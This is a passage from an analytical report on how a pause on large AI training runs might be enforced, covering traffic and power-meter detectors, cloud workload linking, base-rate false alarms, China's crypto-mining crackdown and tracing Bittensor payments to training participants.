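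They also varied the length of the recording. Accuracy rose as recordings grew from one minute to four, held steady up to seven, and then declined. Longer recordings included idle time and several rounds, and averaging over them hid the pattern. The same problem would arise in detecting wide-area training, where rounds are much longer, so investigators would probably need to know roughly how long a round lasts before choosing a recording length.

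With unfamiliar model types, statistics such as the number of packets per second did slightly better alone than combined with details of individual packets. This is encouraging for anyone with coarse data, but per-second counts are still far more detailed than a typical flow record. *FLINT* (2026), which attempts a similar identification from 5G radio signals, also found that coarse communication statistics could not separate modern model families.

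In these experiments, the eavesdropper already knows that a device is training a model and tries to work out what kind. The enforcer first has to pick out the training from other traffic, and would care much less about the kind of model.

### A detector for power readings

The most careful measurement of false alarms comes from a study of electricity use rather than traffic. In ordinary synchronous training, thousands of chips compute and then exchange gradients in step, about once a second, so their power use rises and falls in the same rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a program that finds this rhythm in the readings of a single meter outside the operator's control.

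The rhythm is hard to detect because its frequency changes, for example when a chip overheats and the others have to wait for it. The program cuts a five-minute recording into overlapping 16-second pieces and measures the strength of each frequency in each piece. It then searches for the strongest path of frequencies through the pieces, with a penalty for every change of frequency. Training should produce a continuous path, whereas fluctuations from inference spread over many frequencies.

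Kimpson and colleagues tested this on simulated power recordings, 200 with training and 200 with inference instead. They set the alarm threshold so that 1% of the recordings without the main training run would trigger it. The program found at least 96% of the training runs, even when the rhythm drifted a lot. A simpler test for a fixed frequency found 98% of runs when the rhythm was perfectly steady, but only 59% when it drifted slightly. The autocorrelation test also assumes a fixed period, so it may miss runs whose rhythm drifts.

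Only one of the eight tested ways of disguising a training run greatly reduced detection. In its most effective form, it hid up to 73% of the five-minute recordings, but over a full day the program still caught 87% of such runs, with a false-alarm rate of about 0.1% per day. In small experiments, this disguise also raised the computation needed to train an equally good model by 93% or more.

Kimpson and colleagues say that their program detects a periodic schedule rather than training itself. Other regular workloads, including some large batches of inference, can also trigger it, as can a chip's own power management. All the readings were simulated, and they had no measurements to check their model of inference against. They cite two experiments on real hardware. In one, a fast probe on a chip's power cable identified training with 97% accuracy. In the other, readings from the chip's own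 sensors did so with 98% accuracy, which fell to 43–87% for the hardest disguised workloads.

For wide-area training, the main problem is that someone has to install a meter that takes at least two readings a second, because household smart meters usually record only every 15 or 30 minutes. The training cycle may also be too slow for the program, which searches for cycles of roughly 0.6 to 3.3 seconds. Covenant-72B's nodes took 30 training steps in 20 minutes, or one every 40 seconds. The program could search for slower cycles with longer recordings, but nobody has shown how well that would work. A power meter therefore looks more useful for checking a suspected site than for finding one.

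None of the detectors described so far has been tested on finding a real wide-area training run in ordinary internet traffic. Jiang and colleagues used real jobs on one company's platform, and the others used test benches or simulations. A test in ordinary traffic would be fairly cheap, because participants in public runs could record their own traffic and researchers could mix it with anonymised records from an internet provider. Detectors built by companies and researchers for cryptocurrency mining have been tested under more realistic conditions.

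### Linking workloads in the cloud

Cloud companies have better information and far fewer customers. Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, argue that these advantages are enough to catch compute structuring, the splitting of a run to stay below a reporting threshold. Their argument is theoretical and includes no experiment.

Seferis and Fist assume that fewer than ten cloud companies can host frontier training, and that these companies can verify their customers' identities. The companies would record the hardware and time each customer orders, the network speed between servers, the data traffic in and out, and the energy used. Most already collect this for their own purposes, and some also track how busy the chips are. The companies wouldn't look at code or training data. They would report large workloads to each other or to a regulator,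 using identifiers in place of names. Seferis and Fist regard this sharing as the hardest part politically, because it needs agreement between countries. They also assume that a developer wants a frontier model within about 18 months, so a system succeeds if it stretches training to three years or more.

The method first sorts workloads. A workload counts as training if the customer says it is, or if its total computation, its speed and the bandwidth between its servers all exceed set thresholds. If it exceeds only one or two of these thresholds, it counts as "potentially training". Seferis and Fist argue that disguises don't help much at this stage, because an operator who adds misleading activity to a workload still has to do the computation that training requires.

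A second program then looks at each customer's suspicious workloads together. It adds up the computation of workloads that ran one after another, in case each continued training the previous one's model. It does the same for workloads that ran at the same time if they exchanged a lot of data. It also tries combinations of sequential and simultaneous workloads. If any total exceeds the legal threshold, or if the combined speed is high enough for frontier training, the customer is due for an inspection.

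Low-communication training is the obvious challenge to this. Seferis and Fist argue that even after a 1,000-fold reduction, a frontier run would still exchange a very large amount of data at regular intervals. They add that an ordinary training job has no reason to exchange data with the outside world, so any that does is suspicious. The low-communication experiments available to them were about a thousand times smaller than frontier runs, and they doubted that the methods would scale. They concede that detection fails if the parts of a run can train almost independently and exchange hardly any data.

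The paper's case is fairly convincing for a company secretly splitting a frontier run between a few large clusters, but weaker for the runs that a strict pause would have to catch. For example, the paper suggests examining workloads above 10²⁴ FLOP when the legal threshold is 10²⁶, but all of Covenant-72B took less than half of 10²⁴. The speed threshold would correspond to roughly 1,000 H100-equivalents, whereas each Covenant-72B participant had about 18. The participants were also separate customers, and they exchanged data through an outside storage company rather than directly.

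If a regulator lowered the ban's threshold to 10²⁴ FLOP and cloud companies kept the same hundredfold margin, the companies would have to examine every workload above 10²² FLOP. A single server with eight H100 chips would reach that in about five weeks of normal use, so they would have to examine many ordinary businesses. Seferis and Fist accept extra false alarms because very few companies can afford frontier training, but that reasoning doesn't hold at such a low threshold.

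### The base-rate problem

False alarms matter far more when the detector has to watch the general public. Suppose that a country has 100 million internet lines and that 1,000 of them serve training nodes. The base rate, meaning the share of watched lines that really are nodes, is 0.001%. Suppose also that a detector finds 95% of the nodes and has a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, which is ten times better than the rate Kimpson and colleagues used for a single recording. It will flag

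1,000 × 0.95 = 950 real nodes

99,999,000 × 0.001 ≈ 100,000 innocent lines

Fewer than one flag in 100 is correct. Improving the detection rate to 100% would add only 50 correct flags, so the share of flags that are correct depends almost entirely on the false-alarm rate. Half the flags would be correct if the detector wrongly flagged only about one innocent line in 100,000.

The assumption of 1,000 nodes is also generous, because Covenant-72B had about 20 participants at a time, in an unknown number of countries. The table shows the share of flags that would be correct in each case.

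| False-alarm rate | Innocent lines flagged | Correct flags, 1,000 nodes | Correct flags, 20 nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,000,000 | 0.1% | 0.002% |
| 0.1% | 100,000 | 0.9% | 0.02% |
| 0.001% | 1,000 | 49% | 1.9% |

A second test would help a great deal if its errors were independent of the first test's. Suppose the detector checks the flagged lines for bursts that coincide with bursts on other lines, and this test has the same error rates. About 100 innocent lines would remain alongside 900 real nodes. In practice, the errors are likely to be related. For example, a company that backs up its branch offices every hour would trigger the volume, period and coincidence tests for the same reason. The number of innocent lines remaining is probably between 100 and 100,000, and only measurements on real traffic could narrow that range.

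These figures are for one decision per line. A detector that makes a new decision every month will keep flagging new innocent lines unless its threshold accounts for the repeated decisions.

### Is monitoring by internet providers worthwhile?

Rahman recommends against having internet providers monitor traffic for training. Of the six countermeasures he assesses, it is the only one he rates "very low" in effectiveness against both governments and everyone else, and he judges its burden on the public to be medium. He argues that encryption leaves an observer only the volume and routing of the traffic, and that operators can change the pattern and obscure the routing without slowing the training. He adds that a large run would need less than 40 Mb/s per node, well within the average American connection of 310 Mb/s down and 57 Mb/s up. He calls for more research into whether any detection method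 is feasible, but expects the problem to favour the evaders.

The comparison with connection speeds is the weakest part of this argument, because it shows only that a household line could carry the traffic, not that the traffic would go unnoticed. A node transferring data at a steady 40 Mb/s would move many times more in a month than an average home. Changing when the node transfers data doesn't reduce that total, and with current methods, reducing it by a large amount would make the model worse.

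A node in a private home should be quite easy to pick out by volume, provided that it sends pseudo-gradients. Whether the monitoring is worthwhile depends on how many other homes upload as much. If one household in 1,000 uploads several terabytes a month for other reasons, the false-alarm rate is at least 0.1%, and among 100 million households the enforcer would have 100,000 innocent ones to investigate. Many nodes will also be in offices or data centres, where such volumes are normal.

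Rahman's verdict therefore seems right for a system that screens the whole population, even though traffic volume reveals more than he suggests, but it is less clearly right for one that checks a short list. If sales records or a tip narrowed the search to 10,000 sites with suitable hardware, 1,000 of them nodes, the same detector would flag 950 nodes and only 9 innocent sites. It would probably flag more innocent sites in practice, because people who own AI chips move a lot of data for legitimate reasons. But even with a false-alarm rate of 5%, it would flag 450 innocent sites, and about two-thirds of its flags would be correct.

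## What the search for banned cryptocurrency mining showed

Governments have already searched for another kind of forbidden computing spread over many sites. China banned cryptocurrency mining in 2021. In mining, computers compete to solve puzzles that secure a currency's transaction record, and the winner earns new coins. A mine can be a hall full of specialised machines or one PC in a dormitory. Most miners connect to a mining pool, a service that divides the work among participants and shares out the rewards. Like a training node, a miner has to stay in regular contact with other computers over the internet.

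### How China looked for miners

In April 2021 China had 46% of the world's Bitcoin mining, according to figures cited by The Edge Singapore. *The Challenge of Regulating Dirty New Industries* (George, Han and Salvo, 2026) reports that nearly 90% of that was in four provinces with cheap electricity. A central government committee announced a crackdown on mining on 21 May, and within a month all four provinces had ordered mines to close. Sichuan, for example, told local electricity companies to find the mines and stop supplying them. By comparing these provinces with the rest of the country, George and colleagues estimate that the ban cut electricity use by about 4,700 gigawatt-hours (GWh) a month, or 0.59% of China's total.

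Traffic monitoring became important for finding the smaller miners who remained. In early September, investigators in Zhejiang province looking for people who mined at the state's expense screened 4,699 internet addresses suspected of mining and picked out 184 at 77 public bodies, according to Cryptonewz (2021). An inspection team from the Communist Party's disciplinary commission, the internet and telecoms regulators and the police then visited 20 of those bodies.

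Jiangsu's telecoms regulator published a more detailed count in October. Forkast's *China’s Jiangsu province works to wipe out covert crypto mining* reports 4,502 addresses, 136.77 Mb/s of outgoing traffic related to mining pools, and 260,000 kilowatt-hours of electricity a day. About 21% of the addresses were in government agencies, public schools and enterprises, according to The Block's *China’s escalated crypto mining crackdown sparks a new round* (2021). The electricity comes to about 7.8 GWh a month, one six-hundredth of what the ban had saved in the four mining provinces. Most of the ban's early effect therefore came from closing large sites, and the traffic search dealt with a small remainder of the mining.

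The search started with the mining pools. A miner told The Block that the police already knew the addresses of the major pools, so the three state-owned telecoms companies could help identify the customers who connected to them. A photographed page, apparently from an investigation in Shanghai, listed miners' addresses beside the pools they used and the currencies they were probably mining. Other miners described a phone call from their internet provider, followed by a visit.

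*虚拟货币挖矿木马行为监测技术研究与应用* (Zhou, Dong and colleagues, 2022), a paper from a state telecoms research institute, describes monitoring that also recognises the protocols mining software uses. The researchers applied it to real network traffic. The security company Qihoo 360 built a similar system that could help the government. Forkast reports that this system detected an average of 109,000 active mining addresses a day in November 2021.

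These searches seem to have been better at finding mining than at finding the people responsible. Peking University (2021) checked machines that the authorities had flagged and found that most had malware that was mining for someone else. Investigators in Zhejiang also found infected computers, according to Forkast. The authorities there shut down 68 machines and punished 48 people, 21 of whom worked for state-owned bodies or Communist Party agencies.

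### Electricity records and tip-offs

Fortune's *Hundreds of banned crypto miners were using electricity at China’s state firms* (2021) reports that China's economic planning agency asked local officials to investigate abnormal electricity use. The Block adds that the state electricity company was getting better at spotting such use in homes and businesses. Electricity records also complemented the traffic search, because investigators could trace an internet address to an account with the power company.

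These miners used only 0.01% of Jiangsu's electricity, so provincial totals would have been useless for finding them. Individual meters were more promising, because the average flagged address used about 58 kilowatt-hours a day. That is equivalent to a constant 2.4 kilowatts, roughly what two American homes use, and would stand out in a flat but not in a factory.

Inner Mongolia, one of the four mining provinces, also asked the public for help, and had set up a platform for reporting mines by May 2021, according to Carbon Brief's *China Briefing, 27 May 2021* (2021). The risk of being reported may matter even when nobody comes forward. One miner told The Block that hiding a medium-sized operation depended heavily on personal trust because someone might report it.

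### Why mining came back

Estimates of each country's share use the hash rate, the number of guesses at the puzzle that miners make per second. One exahash per second (EH/s) is 10^18 guesses per second. The table combines two series that use different methods, so small differences between them mean little.

| Date | China's estimated share | Estimate from |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | 46% | Cambridge |
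| July–August 2021 | 0% | Cambridge |
| September 2021 | 22.3% | Cambridge |
| January 2022 | 21.1% | Cambridge |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 14.1% | Hashrate Index |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 12.0% | Hashrate Index |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 12.2% | Hashrate Index |

The zero reported for China is almost certainly wrong. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022) explains that the Cambridge figures come from a few large pools, which record where their miners appear to be. George and colleagues put these pools' share of world mining at only 32–38%. Miners can also disguise their location. Cambridge doubts that anyone could have built so many mines in one month, and thinks that many Chinese miners had carried on in secret and later became less careful. Its totals support this, since China's hash rate appeared to rise by 30 EH/s between August and September, while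 the world's rose by only about 16.

Miners in China did shut down, though. The world's hash rate fell to 57 EH/s in late June 2021, and George and colleagues found that the drop closely matched Cambridge's estimate of China's hash rate before the ban. Electricity use also fell in three of the four provinces. Sichuan was the exception, perhaps because miners there could use small dams that were not connected to the grid, or because its government was more lenient at first.

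Hashrate Index, a data service run by the mining company Luxor, combines pool data with sales of mining machines and the spread of mining software. Its estimates are also uncertain. Particle.news' *China Quietly Reclaims No. 3 Spot in Bitcoin Mining* cites a rival estimate of 15–20% for China's share of mining in late 2025. In December 2025 the world's hash rate dropped by about 100 EH/s in a day. ForkLog (2025) reports that the founder of a mining-hardware company blamed closures in Xinjiang. But Hashrate Index's figure for China fell only from 145 EH/s in its *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (2025) to 120 EH/s the following spring. Either most of the machines soon restarted, or the drop had other causes, or China had more miners than the index had assumed.

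*Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (Philpot, 2026) gives the latest figure for China, about 115 EH/s. This is more than before the ban, when China's 46% share of the world total was at most about 90 EH/s. Newer machines make far more guesses with the same electricity, so a smaller hidden industry can do more work. As AI chips improve, a pause regime with a fixed FLOP limit would have the same problem.

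China's return to mining is weak evidence that miners are hard to find, because enforcement probably weakened more than detection did. Machines still in use typically need 14 to 25 joules per trillion guesses, so 115 EH/s requires roughly 2 to 3 gigawatts, as much as two or three nuclear reactors produce. Some of that may be off the grid, but power companies and local officials could hardly overlook all the rest. LexisNexis' *Bitcoin mining in China rebounds, defying 2021 ban* mentions cheap electricity and a data-centre boom in energy-rich provinces, which suggests that some local authorities had little reason to object.

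George and colleagues found that China exported more mining machines after the ban, many of them to American states that already had mines, and that the extra electricity use there cancelled out about a third of the ban's savings. An AI agreement that included both China and the United States would at least prevent hardware from escaping restrictions by moving from one to the other.

Venezuela reaffirmed a total ban in May 2026, yet its estimated hash rate rose by about 20% in the following quarter's figures. Philpot quotes an expert who attributes the increase to the state, which runs most of the country's mines while shutting down private ones on the residential grid.

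### Detectors tested on mining traffic

Lists of pools have to be kept up to date, and miners can connect through unlisted intermediaries, so researchers have tried to recognise mining from the traffic pattern alone. In *CryptoCatch*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026) ran mining software for seven currencies on machines in their own network and recorded the encrypted traffic. More than half of the mining packets were between 105 and 110 bytes long, compared with less than a tenth of ordinary packets. Their program classifies each group of ten packets from a connection by size and timing.

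The best classifier found 99% of the mining traffic, and 99% of its flags were correct. The test contained similar amounts of mining and ordinary traffic, so this implies a false-alarm rate of about 1%. That would be far too high for screening a whole population, as the base-rate figures for training nodes showed.

Shi and colleagues added a second check that doesn't depend on the traffic pattern. The program contacts the suspected server as a new miner would and checks for a pool's reply. This worked for 147 of the 149 pool addresses they tried. They report false positives below 5% with this check, compared with an industry average of around 30%.

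The test traffic did not resemble the traffic on an internet provider's network. The ordinary half came from a public dataset recorded in 2017 from 25 users, while most of the mining traffic came from the researchers' own machines, so the classifier may partly have learned to tell the two networks apart. An earlier detector, in *Cryptomining Makes Noise* (2019), was tested against an even narrower range of ordinary traffic, which came from office software, Skype and YouTube.

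*A Retrospective Analysis of User Exposure to (Illicit) Cryptocurrency Mining* (2020) searched real networks for websites that mine on their visitors' devices. It covered North American campus networks with more than 100,000 users and a European mobile operator with tens of millions of subscribers. It looked for connections to known mining services, much as the Chinese authorities did, and did not try to recognise mining by the rhythm of its traffic.

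Sampling is one reason lists are more practical on a large network. In Shi and colleagues' recordings, mining cryptocurrencies other than Bitcoin produced roughly 10 to 60 packets a minute. A router that records one packet in 1,000 would catch at most a few of these an hour, too few to show a pattern. But a single packet is enough to reveal a connection to a known pool.

### How training differs from mining

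The table compares the miners found in Jiangsu with the nodes of Covenant-72B. Its figures are averages from one province and one training run, so other cases could be quite different.

| | Pool mining | Wide-area training |
|---|---|---|
| Average upload per site | 0.03 Mb/s | 12.5 Mb/s |
| Pattern | Small packets at all hours | About 2 GB every 21 minutes |
| Average power per site | 2.4 kW | At least 8 kW while computing |
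| Destination | Known mining pools | Other nodes or a shared storage service |

Training is much easier than mining to detect by traffic volume. A Covenant-72B node uploaded about 400 times as much as an average Jiangsu address, which sent about 10 GB a month. One of the node's 2 GB uploads contains nearly twice as many packets as all the mining traffic in Shi and colleagues' dataset. Uploads that large show up clearly even in sampled records, whereas the Jiangsu miners could never have been found by volume alone. The node also uses more than three times as much electricity, but that helps detection only if the node is somewhere that normally uses little power.

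An enforcer would probably also find fewer unwitting participants in AI training than in mining. Malware can mine on almost any computer, but an ordinary infected PC could not replace a server with eight B200 chips. This advantage would shrink if training moved to consumer hardware.

Mining is easier to detect than distributed training from where its traffic goes. Shi and colleagues note that for each of the main currencies they studied, the ten largest pools handled more than 92% of the computing power. An enforcer who watches for connections to those pools can find miners all over the country. Distributed training has no comparable set of destinations to watch, because the nodes connect either to a general-purpose service such as Cloudflare or directly to each other.

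The second check would also be harder to copy for AI training. A public mining pool has to answer strangers because it needs new miners, but the organiser of a concealed training run can ignore anyone without the right credentials. Training software also has no common equivalent of Stratum, the protocol that most pools use, so a test for one project's software might miss another's.

On the other hand, an investigator who finds a training node that connects directly to its partners can trace those partners through its connections, whereas finding one miner doesn't reveal the others in its pool, because they work independently.

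Missing a few sites would matter much more in an AI pause than in China's mining ban. China wanted to save electricity, and each miner it missed used only a little. The Covenant-72B training run got nearly halfway to the proposed ban's threshold with only about 20 sites at a time. An enforcer could find most of the country's illegal AI hardware and still miss an entire run of that size.

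## Tracing payments to hardware providers

A server with eight B200 chips costs roughly half a million dollars, and few owners will lend one to strangers for free. The Covenant-72B project paid its participants in cryptocurrency and recorded the payments on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain jointly and anyone can read. These records give an enforcer a much better starting point than internet traffic, where the enforcer would have to pick a few nodes out of millions of ordinary connections. The enforcer begins with a list of participants, though it identifies them by account number rather than by name.

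### From registration to cash

Covenant-72B ran on Bittensor, a blockchain with its own currency, TAO. Bittensor has 128 "subnets", each of which pays for a particular kind of work, and Subnet 3 paid for training. To join a subnet, a participant registers a cryptographic key, the hotkey, which identifies their node. According to Bittensor's *neuron precompile*, registering also destroys ("burns") some TAO as a fee. A second key, the coldkey, belongs to the account that owns the node.

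The node then trains and submits its pseudo-gradients, and validators decide how much each one is worth. Validators are participants who put down TAO as a deposit, which they can lose if they cheat. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs*, describe the scoring system, Gauntlet, which they first used to train a model with 1.2 billion parameters. The validator measures the model's error on a random sample of text, applies a scaled-down version of the node's update, and measures the error again:

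improvement = L(θ) − L(θ − βΔ)

L is the error, θ the current parameters, Δ the node's pseudo-gradient and β a small scaling factor. Gauntlet's Δ has the opposite sign to the change θᵢ − θ described earlier, so applying the update means subtracting Δ. The result varies a lot between rounds, even for the same node, so the validator uses it only to rank the nodes it has just tested. The validator also keeps a running rating for each node, much as chess federations do for players.

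Some participants will try to get paid without doing the work, for example by copying another node's update. Gauntlet therefore assigns each node its own text to train on. An honest update should improve the model more on that text than on other text. If a node's updates repeatedly fail this test, Gauntlet multiplies the node's rating by a number close to zero. Gauntlet also cuts this multiplier by a quarter each time a node submits late or falls out of step with the shared model, so three failures in a row cut it by more than half.

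The rating times the multiplier gives the node's score, s, and its share of the pay is

share = (s − s_min)² / Σ (s − s_min)²

where s_min is the lowest score and the sum covers all nodes. Because of the square, a node that is twice as far above the minimum earns four times as much. Lidin and colleagues chose this so that someone with ten chips would run one strong node rather than ten weak ones.

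Validators post these shares on-chain, and the protocol issues new tokens accordingly. Since February 2025, each subnet has had its own token, which trades against TAO in an automated pool (Gaspar, 2026, *State of Bittensor*). To get ordinary money, a participant swaps subnet tokens for TAO in the pool, sends the TAO to a cryptocurrency exchange and sells it there. Anyone can see each step up to the exchange. Learn Bittensor's *τemplar*, written after the 1.2-billion-parameter run, reports that top participants earned up to 28 TAO a day, which would be about $9,400 at the early April 2026 price.

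A payment for training is fairly good evidence that someone trained, because a validator has tested the work. It is better evidence than a burst of traffic every 21 minutes. However, a subnet also pays its owner and its validators, so an investigator would have to check what an account was being paid for. According to Bittensor's *Releases*, an upgrade in October 2026 lets each subnet pay up to 33% to its owner and up to 50% to validators, as long as at least 33% goes to the participants who do the work.

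### What Bittensor and Psyche publish

Bittensor's *serve-axon* documents a command that publishes a node's internet address and port on the chain so that validators know where to connect. With that address, an enforcer could ask the internet provider for the customer's name without tracing any payments. But publishing it is optional. Docs.rs' *bittensor-rs 0.1.1*, which documents software for reading the chain, lists the address among a node's details only "if published". Covenant-72B's nodes had little reason to publish one, because they exchanged files through Cloudflare and nobody needed to connect to them directly.

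They did have to publish the location of their Cloudflare storage and a key for reading it. Bittensor's *commitments* documents a query that lists the data accounts have posted on a subnet, with the hotkey and block number for each post. A block is a batch of ledger entries, so its number shows when the data was posted. During the run, anyone could have used the published keys to download the pseudo-gradients and see when each one arrived. Templar Research presents these time-stamped records as an advantage, because they make rewards depend on behaviour that others can verify.

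The storage location may also be the quickest way to find a participant. Cloudflare would normally know who pays for a storage account and which IP addresses upload to it, so one legal request could replace a long search through token transfers.

Psyche, a training network built by the start-up Nous Research, runs on Solana, a general-purpose blockchain, and publishes a different set of records. Nous Research's *Democratizing AI* describes a program on the blockchain, called the coordinator, that keeps the list of participants, assigns training text and moves the run from one stage to the next. Some nodes act as witnesses and send the coordinator compact proofs that the others have shared their results. Nodes find each other by public key rather than internet address, so the coordinator does not need to publish addresses. They then connect directly in about 90% of cases, so a participant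 could see the addresses of many of its partners, though a reader of the blockchain could not.

| | Subnet 3, during Covenant-72B | Psyche |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Hotkey and coldkey of each node | List kept by the coordinator |
| Internet address | Optional | Not used to identify nodes |
| Updates | Storage location and read key | Nodes send them to each other |
| Evidence of work | Validators' scores | Witnesses' proofs |
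| Payment | Tokens issued to each account | Not part of the published design |

The last row shows a serious gap. Psyche's coordinator can show that an account took part in training, but without a payment there may be no transaction linking the account to an exchange.

### Seventy identities, about 17 nodes

Lidin and colleagues searched the blockchain for everyone who had contributed to Covenant-72B and found at least 70 distinct identities. An average of 16.9 nodes contributed to each round, and the organisers never accepted more than 20. The total number of identities is higher because participants came and went over about six months, and the reward system made it worthwhile for others to replace those who left.

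The 70 identities are slot numbers on the subnet, and a slot can pass from one owner to another. Lidin and colleagues therefore call 70 a lower bound on the number of participants. This would be right if each person had held only one slot, but in an earlier paper they expect some people to register several nodes and design the pay formula to discourage it. The number of people behind Covenant-72B could therefore be higher or lower than 70. The evidence does not support press reports of "more than 70 independent contributors", since nobody has shown that the contributors were independent of each other.

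Counting coldkeys would be better than counting slots, because two nodes with the same coldkey almost certainly have the same owner. It would still count an owner with several coldkeys more than once. None of these counts gives the amount of hardware, because some participants brought more than the required eight chips.

The record is more useful for estimating the size of the run. Under the published settings, each node processed 30 × 192 × 2,048 ≈ 11.8 million tokens per round. With 16.9 nodes over about 6,190 rounds, this comes to 1.23 trillion tokens, or 5.4×10^23 FLOP. This is about 12% higher than the organisers' own figure of about 1.1 trillion tokens. Templar Research explains that the organisers had to estimate the total in much the same way, because nodes send only their pseudo-gradients, and that they corrected for failed uploads, which may account for some of the difference.

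An enforcer could have watched Covenant-72B approach a FLOP limit almost in real time. This depends on the organisers publishing the model's size and training settings. From the accounts alone, an enforcer would know only how many nodes were being paid.

### From an account to a person

Investigators usually start by grouping accounts that seem to have the same owner. On Bittensor, the clearest sign is a shared coldkey. Another is that one account paid the registration fees for several others. Exchanges also typically give each customer a personal deposit address, so two accounts that keep sending money to the same address probably belong to the same customer. The exchange can then name that customer, provided it checked their identity and the enforcer has the legal power to ask.

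Each of these links can be wrong. A hosting company may run nodes for many clients from one account, and people can sell a registered node along with its keys.

It is hard to say how often tracing fails, because most measurements concern Bitcoin. A Bitcoin payment often draws on several addresses at once, and tracing software treats them as having one owner. In a 2015 thesis at ETH Zurich, Jonas Nick tested this method on about 37,000 wallets whose addresses had leaked through a software flaw. On average, the method recovered a little under 70% of a wallet's addresses. It is of little use on Bittensor or Solana, where a payment normally comes from a single account.

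Ethereum, the second-largest blockchain, also uses accounts. Friedhelm Victor proposed several ways of grouping them in a 2020 paper and found that shared deposit addresses worked best. Together, his methods could group 17.9% of active accounts, but this figure doesn't measure how many of the groupings were correct. There seems to be no published measurement for Bittensor of either the share of accounts that can be grouped or the accuracy of the groupings.

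American courts have accepted blockchain tracing without a known error rate. Prosecutors used Chainalysis's tracing software in their case against Roman Sterlingov, whom a jury convicted in 2024 of running the Bitcoin-mixing service Bitcoin Fog. Chainalysis's head of investigations testified that she knew of no scientific study of the software's accuracy. The judge admitted the evidence anyway, noting that investigators had often confirmed the software's results by other means. An enforcer would probably also have to treat a traced name as a lead and check it against Cloudflare's records, electricity use or the results of an inspection.

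Errors matter less in payment tracing than in traffic monitoring because the search begins with known participants. If 5% of the names traced from 70 accounts were wrong, three or four innocent people would get a visit.

### What exchanges have to record and report

Exchanges in most large economies must identify their customers and report suspicious transactions. Several newer rules add to these requirements, but governments wrote them all to combat money laundering and tax evasion.

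The travel rule, an international standard that countries write into their own laws, requires an exchange sending cryptocurrency on a customer's behalf to pass on the names of the sender and the recipient. In the United States it applies from $3,000. The EU's version has applied to transfers of any size since 30 December 2024. A participant who sends earnings from a private wallet has no sending exchange, so the basic rule does little to identify them. But for transfers above €1,000, the EU also requires the receiving exchange to check whether the wallet belongs to its customer. The exchange then has a record linking the wallet to a name, which is what an enforcer needs. Someone earning 28 TAO a day would earn more than €1,000 within hours.

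The OECD's Crypto-Asset Reporting Framework requires exchanges to report each customer's yearly totals for each currency to tax authorities. Exchanges in the first group of countries, including the EU and the UK, began collecting the data on 1 January 2026, and governments are due to start exchanging it in 2027. If privacy law allowed, a tax authority could use the totals to list residents who had sold a lot of TAO, but most of them would be investors or people paid by other subnets. The totals would be more useful for confirming a suspicion about someone the enforcer had already identified.

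In 2024, the EU adopted an anti-money-laundering regulation that will bar exchanges from offering anonymous accounts or handling currencies designed to conceal transactions. Its main provisions, including this ban, apply only from July 2027. Until then, national laws based on older EU directives govern most identity checks.

### Covenant AI's break with Bittensor

A dispute in April 2026 showed how quickly outsiders can read these records. On 9 April Covenant AI, the company behind Templar and Covenant-72B, announced that it was leaving Bittensor. The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026) reports that Covenant's founder, Sam Dare, accused Bittensor's co-founder Jacob Steeves of secretly controlling a network he presented as decentralised. Dare said that Steeves had stopped payments to Covenant's three subnets and sold tokens to put pressure on the company. TAO lost 15% of its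 value within two hours.

Within hours, community members had found the wallet they believed to be Dare's. TAO Daily's *The Bittensor Schism* (2026) describes two transfers, of 34,700 and 2,506 TAO, from the sale of Covenant's subnet tokens. Together they account for nearly all of the 37,213 TAO that the wallet had held, worth over $10 million. blocmates' *Everything You Need To Know About the TAO Saga* reports that the money went to Binance. If so, Binance could have confirmed the owner.

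This case was easy because Dare was a public figure, a subnet's owner account is public, and very few people could have sold so many of those tokens. No volunteers would investigate an anonymous participant who sold a few TAO a day.

Even here, accounts differ on when the sale happened. CryptoSlate places it before the announcement, and TAO Daily places it afterwards. The blockchain's timestamps should settle this. Both accounts could be partly right if Dare sold the subnet tokens before the announcement and moved the TAO after it.

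Anyone could see on the blockchain that Steeves had sold some of his tokens in Covenant's subnets, but not whether he meant the sale as a threat. He admitted the sale, but said that the subnets were not running and that he had sold less than 1% of what he had invested. He told critics that the visibility of his trades was "impossible to avoid", according to The Defiant's *tao tanks 20 as major subnet developer accuses bittensor founder*.

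The dispute also raised the question of who could cut off payments to a training run. Steeves denied having any special power to do so. He said his sale had affected the subnets' income only in the way any investor's sale would, because Bittensor gives more TAO to subnets that attract investment. On the day of Dare's announcement, a website called Tao Papers published leaked documents and an analysis of the blockchain. According to Unchained, the site claimed that 38 of 41 network upgrades since 2023 had come from infrastructure that Steeves controlled, and that two other people had signed them off within minutes. If that is right, a pause regime could have tried to stop payments for training by approaching these three people. Gaspar reports a plan to spread this authority among many subnet operators and validators by the end of 2026, which would make such an approach harder.

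A run's organisers can change payment systems, and an enforcer who watches only one blockchain will lose track of those who do. Covenant AI said it would continue its training work outside Bittensor. Nous Research had earlier closed its own Bittensor subnet, and its Psyche network runs on Solana. Payments on the old system may also continue, but for different work. Subnet 3, renamed Teutonic, went on to pay for a training contest with different organisers, according to BlockEden.xyz and later announcements, so its payments were no longer a sign of work for Covenant AI.

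Participants are harder to move to a new network than organisers because, as Gaspar points out, many of them may be anonymous. The organisers would probably have to advertise the move, and an enforcer could read the advertisement too. Steeves has also proposed that subnet owners lock up their tokens for long periods, so that investors, and therefore also an enforcer, would see well in advance if an owner prepared to sell.

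### Runs that leave no public payment

Volunteer runs leave no payment trail because nobody gets paid. Token networks may not leave one either. According to Gaspar, 67 of Bittensor's 128 subnets were burning at least 99% of the tokens meant for participants in mid-April 2026. Subnet owners have a reason to burn them, because participants who sell their tokens drive down the subnet's income. Gaspar asks how, if at all, participants in those subnets get paid. Steeves said that Covenant's subnets had also been burning nearly all of these tokens by the time of the split.

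Other organisers rent hardware under ordinary contracts and pay by bank transfer. Banks and cloud companies keep good records of these payments, but the records are private, and an invoice for renting chips to train a model may look the same as one for running a chatbot. Some cryptocurrencies conceal the sender, recipient and amount, so the methods that work on Bittensor's open ledger would not work on them.

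An organisation that owns all its nodes does not pay anyone for computing time, so investigators would need to trace its payments for hardware instead. This kind of concealed operation would be the greatest concern under a pause regime.

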